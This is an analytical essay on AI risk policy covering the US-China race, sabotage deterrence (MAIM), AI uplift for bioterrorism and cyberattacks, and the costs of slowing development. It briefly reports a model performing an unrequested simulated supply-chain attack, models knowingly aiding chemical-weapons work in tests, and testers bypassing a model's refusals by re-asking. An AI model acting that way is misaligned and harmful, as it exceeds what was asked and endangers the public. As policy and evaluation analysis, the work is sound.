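Anthropic's 2028 paper makes the strongest general case that falling behind is dangerous. It assumes that by 2028, AI systems will do the work of a "country of geniuses in a data center". In its scenario, computing power largely determines which country has the best systems, and an early lead grows because those systems help design their successors. The leading country also advances faster in chips, biotechnology and materials, and its army deploys new AI capabilities within weeks.

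Anthropic's most convincing example is Mythos, a model that can find software flaws on its own and combine them into an attack. With its help, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built Mythos first, Beijing could have used the flaws it found to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed them.

In Anthropic's good scenario, China can't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. That gives democracies time to set the rules, and America's "overwhelming" advantage deters aggression. In the bad scenario, Chinese models remain slightly worse than American ones, but China adopts them faster, sells them more cheaply and has a powerful force of hackers. America therefore loses power even though it still has better models. Racing to improve those models would not fix that without faster adoption and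 better defences, and a short slowdown would not necessarily bring about the bad scenario.

Bauschard agrees that America can't just stop while China continues, but he thinks the argument skips the questions of what a country leads in, whether the advantage works outside a test and how long it lasts. A better model doesn't produce drones by itself, because someone has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units that will fly them. China might have more AI in its factories while America has better military software. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* goes further and compares Anthropic's confidence in its beliefs about China to religious dogma.

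Bauschard's questions are fair, and Anthropic can answer them best in the case of hacking. Hacking needs no new factories, and a few months' lead could be enough to break into systems that are hard to repair. It is less clear that this would let China dominate America. Mint's *Anthropic vs. China* argues that China is just as exposed to a crippling cyberattack, partly because its people have almost stopped using cash. Fear of retaliation should therefore deter open attacks, though it would do much less to prevent spying or hidden access.

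Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei fears both outcomes from a Chinese lead. But if AI is likely to escape control, America's lead could be as dangerous as China's.

### Decisive advantage and the fear of it

To give orders to Washington, a country would need a "decisive strategic advantage", an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014. Being able to win a war over Taiwan would not be enough. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* argues that the case for racing rests on the unstated belief that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage.

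Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to using AI to coerce a rival. However good a country's AI is, it can't safely impose its will on a state that could destroy its cities in response. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes two levels of superiority. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure would give only "subnuclear dominance", because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would take that ability away, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by shooting down every missile. Nobody knows whether AI could make this possible. It would probably also require a great deal of new military hardware, which takes time to build and is hard to hide.

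The quickest way for a state to gain a large lead would be to have AI take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. A rival seven months behind would then trail by almost six years of progress at the old rate.

Fear that a rival will gain such an advantage can cause a war even if no state is close to gaining it. This is an extreme form of the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI meets the second condition because the same model can find software flaws to fix or to exploit, and the same data centre can run a model for customers or train a new one.

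A little arithmetic shows why a frightened state might strike first. Let q be the chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage and use it, and let D be the harm if it does. An attack now would prevent this with probability a, and would cost C, including any retaliation. Attacking looks better than waiting when

q > C / (aD).

If D is 100, C is 20 and an attack would work half the time, the threshold is 40%. If hackers could achieve the same result with less risk of retaliation, C might be 5, and the threshold would fall to 10%.

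This can happen even if neither state wants destruction, because a leader with peaceful plans can't prove that they are peaceful. People in China already doubt American intentions. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher wrote in a widely read blog post that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He is only one engineer, but Anthropic's promise to set good rules for everyone is unlikely to reassure Beijing any more than it reassures him.

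Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late. A long lead, which Anthropic expects to deter aggression, could therefore also provoke it.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that America seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. America did neither, and it survived both countries becoming nuclear powers, which gives some reason for calm. But its leaders did not believe that either rival was about to gain total control.

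Fear can also make states careless with their own projects. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought no one should accept more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept more than a 10% chance of losing control of their own system.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

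Hendrycks and colleagues think this fear could also produce a stalemate. They call it **Mutual Assured AI Malfunction**, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained America and the Soviet Union. Under MAIM, each state threatens to disable any rival project that looks like a bid for a strategic monopoly. It could do so in increasingly serious ways:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read developers' messages and learn what they are building.
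2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders corrupt training data, damage model weights or make chips fail more often.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers delete code or shut down a data centre's power or cooling.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or saboteurs hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The state attacks many data centres or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

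The threat of attack might deter a state from seeking AI dominance because a project that costs hundreds of billions of dollars is hard to protect. No defence can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. If every government knows this, none should expect to finish such a project, and deterrence would not require them to negotiate a long treaty first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the AI superpowers are already in this position.

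Nuclear deterrence is simpler than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) because states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state must act before any attack, based on what it thinks a rival is building. A project that improves its methods on existing chips may show few outward signs, and a system that made ten years of progress in one year would leave rivals little time to notice. Spies will also make mistakes. Suppose a government watches 100 large AI projects, two of which are bids for dominance, and sabotages every project it suspects. If its spies recognise both bids but wrongly suspect a tenth of the other projects, it will sabotage about 12 projects, about ten of them harmless.

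A state that threatens to attack a rival's AI projects also has to decide how much progress is too much. Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, but they don't say how large, and they list defining the threshold among the problems with no neat solution. An American company could therefore cross China's threshold while believing that it was only building a better product. China has evidently tolerated America's present lead of about seven months, but it might not tolerate the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, especially if AI were speeding up progress so that each month of lead meant a larger gap in capability.

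Threats must also be credible, which is difficult with sabotage. A government can display its missiles, but if it reveals how it would break into a data centre, the owner will fix the vulnerability. Secret sabotage deters nobody if the victim blames a software bug, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that unpredictable failures in training runs are common enough to conceal it. Open attacks make the threat clearer but are much more likely to bring retaliation, since a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

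The threat may also be stronger on one side than the other. Bauschard cites estimates that America has more than ten times as many data centres as China, and several American companies are building frontier models separately. China would have to disable most of them to stop America, while America could concentrate on a few Chinese targets. MAIM might therefore be least effective against the country most likely to seek a monopoly. China could hit more American companies at once by attacking the factories in Taiwan that make their chips, but that would risk the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

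Hendrycks and colleagues propose making Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) safer by having governments explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation and build large data centres far from cities. The threat of sabotage would also give governments a reason to accept inspections that distinguish ordinary commercial services from dangerous projects. These precautions are sensible, but inspections would require much of the trust that MAIM is meant to do without.

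MAIM is a way of slowing the most dangerous work through threats rather than consent. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. But a state that relies on sabotage also has to find its rivals' secret projects. It can attack on suspicion alone, but that also makes the arrangement dangerous.

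### Keeping a lead without provoking an attack

The danger of war over Taiwan and the advantage of finding software flaws first are both reasons for America to keep some lead over China in AI. Neither requires a two-year lead, and both depend as much on weapons, patches and adoption as on having the best model. The danger of a pre-emptive attack favours restraint, especially in automating AI research, which could widen a tolerable gap into a frightening one. America could slow that work while still strengthening its military and cyber defences. This restraint would reassure China only if China could see it.

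Theft depends mainly on security, whatever the pace of development. A stolen model can undo a careful slowdown as easily as it can undo a race. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, the office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. If American developers fixed such weaknesses, Chinese spies would find it harder to steal their models, but also harder to tell whether America was building something that threatened China. Better security would therefore increase America's need for some other way to show what it is not building.

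## Which non-state groups seek mass killing, and how much AI helps them

To kill on a large scale, a terrorist group or lone attacker needs both the intent and the ability. AI mainly affects ability, so the danger it adds depends on how many people already want mass killing and lack only the means. Researchers know about intent mostly from past attacks. The evidence on how AI affects ability comes largely from trials that compare people working with and without AI models, and the best trials used models that are now more than a year old.

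### What terrorists have wanted

In 1975 Brian Jenkins, who studied terrorism at the RAND Corporation, told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). The next year, Foley's *Sedition on the television* quoted him calling terrorists "choreographers of violence" who staged their attacks for television. In 1985 Jenkins still thought that killing large numbers of people with chemical or biological weapons would not advance most groups' political aims, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported.

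After al Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, he revised this view, writing that many terrorists now wanted both the audience and the deaths.

A group that seeks mass killing may see the deaths as a means to another end. *Exploring Terrorist Targeting Preferences* (Libicki, Chalk and Sisson, 2007) considered several explanations of how al Qaeda chose its targets, including that it killed Americans to frighten their government into leaving the Muslim world. A group with that aim has little use for an epidemic, which would soon reach its own supporters. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, notes that al Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person.

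All this assumes that terrorists choose their methods to suit their political goals. Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, calls this the strategic model and disputes it. He thinks many people join terrorist groups mainly for companionship. If he is right, Jenkins's original argument is less reassuring, because a group might use a weapon that didn't help its cause, though people who join for companionship also have little reason to want everyone dead.

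The exceptions are doomsday cults, some extreme environmentalists, and people who believe that humanity should die out. Righetti adds that lone attackers may be more willing to kill indiscriminately, since they have fewer allies they would want to protect. Almost all the experts he interviewed thought the wish to start an epidemic was exceptionally rare, but several thought someone might try it once in a generation.

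### A cult without the skill and an insider with it

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader preached that the apocalypse was near, sought mass killing. Its members included science graduates. Righetti cites estimates that the cult had between $500 million and $2 billion in today's money and spent about $60 million of it on weapons of mass destruction. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread anthrax and a bacterial toxin around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody.

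Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax was a harmless strain used to make vaccines. The cult also failed to spread it effectively, and its leader gave important jobs to loyal followers who lacked the right experience. Richard Danzig and his colleagues, who interviewed former members in prison, concluded that hands-on skill had mattered a great deal. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

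The cult might have learned from an AI model that its anthrax was harmless, since that mistake came from a lack of knowledge. A model would probably have helped less with practical skills, and it could not have made the leader listen to bad news.

In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for years at an Army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from.

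If the FBI was right, Bruce Ivins, an insider, killed five people by mailing anthrax. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich cult that wanted mass killing, had lacked the skill to kill anyone with biological weapons. Ivins already had the training and access, so AI would have added little. But he may not have wanted mass killing, since some of the letters told whoever opened them to take penicillin. The greatest danger comes from someone who has both the skill to make such a weapon and the desire to kill many people with it.

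### The apocalyptic residual

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom argued that human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He called them the **apocalyptic residual**. They do limited harm today because nothing within their reach is destructive enough. Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home. A few people could have destroyed city after city, even though nearly everyone else was decent.

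A little arithmetic shows why threats offer so little protection in such a world. If N people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a chance p of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 63%. If the threat of punishment halved each person's chance, it would still be 39%. For ten states with a 0.1% chance each, the same deterrence would reduce the total from about 1% to 0.5%. Fairly good deterrence would therefore leave a large risk from a million people, even though it achieves a lot against a handful of governments.

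Threats also have less effect on each person, because lone attackers may expect to die or never to be identified. Trade restrains them even less, since they have no exports to lose. Aum attacked even though it had property and businesses to lose. Members later said they released the sarin partly to disrupt a police raid they knew was coming, so imminent punishment seems to have hastened the attack.

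The police can still stop people they can't deter. Studies cited by Righetti found that 26% of lone attackers had told someone their specific plans, and that 76% had let something slip.

### The laboratory trial

Researchers call the extra ability that people get from an AI model **uplift**. The best evidence on uplift in practical biology comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They paid 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

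Both groups worked without teachers or written instructions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results give no sign that AI helped, but nine successes are far too few to show whether it did. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

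After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues did a further analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped a little, may not have helped at all, and almost certainly did not make novices five or ten times as successful. Because the analysis was not planned in advance, it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

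The AI group did get further before failing. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. But on another task the models often gave wrong answers that novices couldn't recognise as wrong. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, and the AI group found AI less helpful by the end than in the second week.

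The trial may overstate what a real attacker could do, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the steps separately. It may also understate how much AI could help someone more skilled at using it. For example, two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, though heavier users did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

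### Why written tests show more uplift

Anthropic's own trial in 2025 found a much larger effect, though it tested written plans rather than laboratory work. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. People using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people with only the internet, a 2.53-fold difference.

These results are compatible because the two trials measured different things. Someone can describe a technique correctly and still be unable to do it. The scoring also differs, since a plan with nine of ten steps right might earn 90%, but a single failed step in the laboratory can ruin the whole project. Raising a score from 25% to 63% therefore doesn't make an attack 2.53 times as likely to succeed.

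Other trials fit this pattern. In a 2026 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on exam-style biology questions as novices without it.

| Trial | People | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026 | Novices | Answer biology questions | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Users of Claude Opus 4 | Write a plan | 2.53 times the mark |
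| Hong and colleagues, main result | Novices | Complete the core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times as likely |
| Hong and colleagues, later analysis | Novices | Succeed at a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times as likely |

The trials used different people and models, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the measured benefit is smallest where people have to do the work with their hands. Zhang, Knight and colleagues also found that novices with AI did worse than the AI alone. This suggests that the benefit in 2025 was limited partly by people's ability to get good help from the models, which could improve even if the models' knowledge of biology did not.

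### What developers say about the 2026 models

In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. None of their plans was fully workable. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping people create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic assesses known weapons separately and has added filters to its models to keep novices from making those weapons.

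A well-resourced attacker is more like Aum than a lone student, so the June judgement is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that earlier models helped novices only modestly. But it suggests that a group with money and trained members, which could already have done some of the work, would now get further.

Anthropic wrote in September that its tests had clearly shown its 2025 models to be well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It could no longer say the same of its current models. This does not show that the current models can provide such help, and Anthropic described its stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic is also evaluating its own models, and it has an interest in finding them safe enough to sell and perhaps also in making them seem powerful.

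A model must also be willing to help. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where they operated a computer. This is a worrying failure of training, but it doesn't show whether the help would have made any difference to an attacker.

### What people have used Claude for

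Anthropic's September report also described five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could support weapons:

- A filter blocked a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute.
- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals.
- Someone had Claude write an entire grant application on pox viruses in about an hour.
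- Another researcher used Claude to catalogue and redesign animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding new medicines.
- The last redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

All five were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. Common Dreams quotes NBC's summary that in each case Anthropic suspected links to a government or military, or found that the researchers had hidden who or where they were, or both. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before its release, calling the cases "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. Weber's description goes further than the evidence Anthropic published. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Volz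 that the company didn't know whether anyone had meant to weaponise the first project.

So none of the five is a known case of a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, but they show how hard it would be to spot someone like the sender of the anthrax letters. Anthropic observes that people who openly say they want to do harm are often not very sophisticated, while a skilled person's requests can look like ordinary science. Its filter kept the bird flu researcher on the company's weakest models, where Claude gave mostly clerical help. But the filter largely failed to hinder the work on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons.

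The report's closest case to terrorism involved conventional weapons. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Volz writes that the context points to the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Claude clearly did work that the group would otherwise have had to recruit people to do. But the Houthis govern territory and have a state sponsor, so they have much more to lose than a lone attacker.

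### Cyberattacks

AI's growing ability to hack is easier to demonstrate, because a model can carry out the whole attack on a computer. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In September 2026 it published tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, with the model's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a simulated attack on outside organisations through their software suppliers, although nobody had asked it to. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

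These tests measure what a model can do by itself, not how much it would add to a particular attacker's abilities. An attack nobody requested is also as much a sign of poor control as of danger from misuse.

Evidence from real crimes also suggests that AI helps attackers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 67.3% had used AI to write malware. Anthropic says lone criminals and activists now attack many victims in campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. In one theft from a software company, AI agents did nearly all the work, and the thieves took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This evidence has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of these crimes would have happened without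 AI.

Most of these hackers wanted money, and thieves usually need their victims to stay in business. Killing large numbers of people by hacking is also difficult, though it may be possible. One group claimed it could control the current in electric car chargers in customers' homes. The best evidence that AI helps attackers comes from hacking, where they seldom try to kill. It is least certain how much AI helps with biological weapons, and one successful attack with them could kill millions.

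### Estimating the expected deaths

An estimate of the risk has to account for both will and ability. Righetti combines them in a model of the risk that a lone attacker or a group of up to five people makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He estimates how many people have the money to try, how many of those could make a virus in a laboratory, and how many of those could also do it in secret. He then multiplies that last number by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the virus spreads, and the number of deaths if it does.

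The table uses his central estimates for a world in which AI adds nothing. The fourth and sixth rows are products of other rows.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Of those, could also do it in secret | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Able people | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
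| Would try each year, per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

(Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation treats it as the share who succeed.)

Together the three groups carry out about 0.0087 attacks a year, or one every 115 years. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.17%. He expects an epidemic to kill 2.5 million people, which gives an average of about 4,300 deaths a year. His published figures, 0.15% and 2,000 deaths, are lower because he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each input from a range instead of multiplying the central estimates.

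Righetti then supposes that future AI teaches laboratory skills and helps attackers plan. The share of science graduates who could make the virus rises from 1% to 11%. For biologists it doubles to 40%, and for everyone else it rises to 1%. He also assumes that graduates and others become twice as likely to try, since people are more willing to attempt what they might achieve. If nobody adds safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic rises to 1.05% and expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year. He values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year. Six subject experts and five expert forecasters reviewed his work and gave somewhat lower figures, with a median of 8,000 deaths a year. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, his estimate would be 50,000.

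### Which input matters most

The most important unknown for the level of risk today is how many biologists would attempt an attack. They make up only 13% of the able people in the table but account for 70% of the expected attacks. Righetti's central estimate is 0.3 per million a year, but he thinks it could be anywhere from 0.03 to 3. With everything else unchanged, the low end would give a 0.06% annual chance of an epidemic and the high end 1.3%, a twentyfold difference. The death toll of an epidemic is even less certain, ranging from 100,000 to 10 million, but it doesn't affect the chance that one happens.

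There is very little evidence on how many people would try. One count found about two science graduates in 30 years who had pursued a biological weapon and might have chosen to cause an epidemic if they could. That suggests a rate of 0.01 per million people a year. Righetti also considered attempts to assassinate American presidents, which suggest a rate of about 0.1, and settled on 0.03 for science graduates. Public records also miss many plots. They list only about eight American cases involving the poison ricin this century, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

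The effect of AI depends most on the share of science graduates who could make the virus. Raising that share from 1% to 11% would alone more than triple the expected number of attacks. No other single change in Righetti's scenario would even double it. With all his changes, graduates would account for 63% of attacks, up from 23%, and biologists' share would fall from 70% to 18%. In this model, AI matters mainly because it gives the ability to a much larger group, even though each person in that group is much less likely to use it.

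The trial by Hong and colleagues, of which Righetti was a senior author, came close to measuring this input. Righetti counts AI as an effective laboratory coach once it raises graduates' success by ten percentage points in a trial. In this trial, the AI group did 1.4 points worse. The upper end of the interval around that result is a success rate of about 17%, which is 2.62 times the rate without AI and nearly 11 points above it. So the models of mid-2025 probably fell well short of Righetti's threshold, though the result doesn't quite rule out that they reached it. His threshold also requires people to make a more difficult virus from start to finish.

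Even if AI only saved time, it could add to the danger by helping people succeed who would otherwise have given up. Righetti estimates that of the people who spend a month on such a project, only about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Aum gave up on biological weapons and turned to sarin.

The model probably understates the total danger from non-state actors, because it leaves out larger groups such as Aum and weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. But its estimates with AI assume that developers and governments do nothing in response. The 90% range in that scenario is about 1,000 to 305,000 deaths a year. People who accept estimates at opposite ends of that range could reasonably favour very different policies, and there have been too few past attempts to easily show who is right.

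### What nobody has measured

The biggest gap in the evidence is that no published trial has measured how much 2026 models help novices in a real laboratory. Written tests suggest that the newer models know much more, but the 2025 trials showed that such tests predict practical success poorly. There also seem to be no published laboratory trials of how much AI helps trained biologists, who are the most likely attackers today by Righetti's figures. If AI doubled their success rate, as he assumes it might, that alone would raise the expected number of attacks by about 70%. All the trials described here concern biology, but Aum killed people with a chemical weapon.

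A better trial would need about four times as many people in each group as Hong and colleagues had. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, it would take roughly 300 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. Researchers would also have to produce results faster. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and the developers had already released better models by the time they published the results in February 2026.

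## Whether misuse calls for slower development or narrower access

The danger of misuse depends on when attackers get a capability, whoever builds it first. The argument for slowing because of misuse has four premises:

1. New capabilities reach attackers.
2. They arrive before the defences against them.
3. Delay lets defences catch up.
4. The benefit of the delay exceeds what people lose by it.

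Even if all four are true, slowing also has to do better than cheaper measures, such as restricting who may use a model.

### How soon attackers get a capability

Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a careful developer can keep a capability from a determined attacker only until open-weight models match the best closed ones.

That lag has averaged four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, whose index combines many tests. On hacking alone, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows that the lag depends on the test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026, matched American models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack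 on a company network that no one was defending, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

The gap between open and closed models may have stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind in hacking in October, when the best of them was GLM-5.3, released in August. It roughly matched the frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever measured. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

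Attackers can run open models cheaply. One attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. It occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip catch up with frontier models within a year. In October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

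New hacking capabilities reach attackers, usually within a year. This is less certain for biological weapons, because someone who downloads a model still needs a laboratory, and the 2025 trial found little sign that AI made novices much better at working in one.

The lag also limits what one company or country can achieve alone, because an attacker only has to wait for the first open release, however careful other developers are. Suppose three developers would publish a dangerous capability after 5, 8 and 12 months. Persuading the fastest not to publish would delay attackers by three months, and persuading the two fastest would delay them by seven. If the fastest developer is Chinese, restricting only American companies would not delay attackers.

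Chinese developers may be becoming more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If the ban takes effect, open models could fall further behind in hacking, but it would not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

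### Whether defences arrive too late

Hackers can learn from a software fix before users receive it, as Lohn warned. In an experiment that Epoch published in October, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding the flaws sooner would not have prevented this. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, would do better to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which doesn't require slowing AI development.

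Other organisations are slower still. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* said that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Defences against disease take the longest. The premise that capabilities arrive before defences is therefore weakest for browsers that update automatically and strongest for hospitals and vaccines.

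### What a delay gains

Suppose a new model shows a dangerous capability, and defences against it take 18 months to put in place. If an open copy of the model appears after 5 months, attackers have 13 months to use the capability before the defences are in place.

The developer could instead delay the model's release for six months while giving defenders early access. If copiers need the released model, perhaps because they train on its outputs, the open copy appears in month 11 and the exposure falls to 7 months. If they can build the capability without it, the copy still appears in month 5 and the exposure remains 13 months.

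By contrast, if slower development makes the model arrive six months later, the demonstration, the copy and the defences all come six months later too. Attackers have to wait longer, which has some value, but the dangerous period is just as long unless defenders start preparing before the capability exists.

| What happens | Defenders start | Open copy appears | Defences ready | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
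| Immediate release | 0 | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Six-month release delay with early access; copiers need the release | 0 | 11 | 18 | 7 |
| The same delay; copiers don't need the release | 0 | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Six-month release delay without early access; copiers need the release | 6 | 11 | 24 | 13 |
| Development six months slower; nobody prepares | 6 | 11 | 24 | 13 |
| Development six months slower; defenders start anyway | 0 | 11 | 18 | 7 |
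| One developer slows; another publishes the capability in month 5; nobody prepares | 5 | 5 | 23 | 18 |

The last row is the worst outcome because someone else releases the capability openly and defenders lose the five months of warning they would have had with a closed model. A developer that slows alone therefore has to be fairly sure that its competitors depend on it.

GLM-5.3 suggests that copiers don't always need the latest closed model. According to the developer's description, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training, during which its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks. The company may also have trained it on the outputs of American models, so these gains don't show that Z.ai could have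 achieved the same result alone. The truth probably lies between the two cases. If copiers would need 8 months without the release instead of 5, the delay would cut the exposure from 13 months to 10.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, gave selected security firms early access and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws, but is much shorter than 18 months.

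The table also counts a month of preparation equally before and after the demonstration, although defenders have to guess what a capability will be before it exists. If half of their early work is useful, six months of it saves only three months, so the exposure is 10 months instead of 7. Some work, such as delivering software updates faster or stockpiling masks, is useful whatever form the threat takes.

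### Toner's case for adapting

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that AI could help terrorists kill thousands or even millions of people. But she disputes that governments must therefore keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely.

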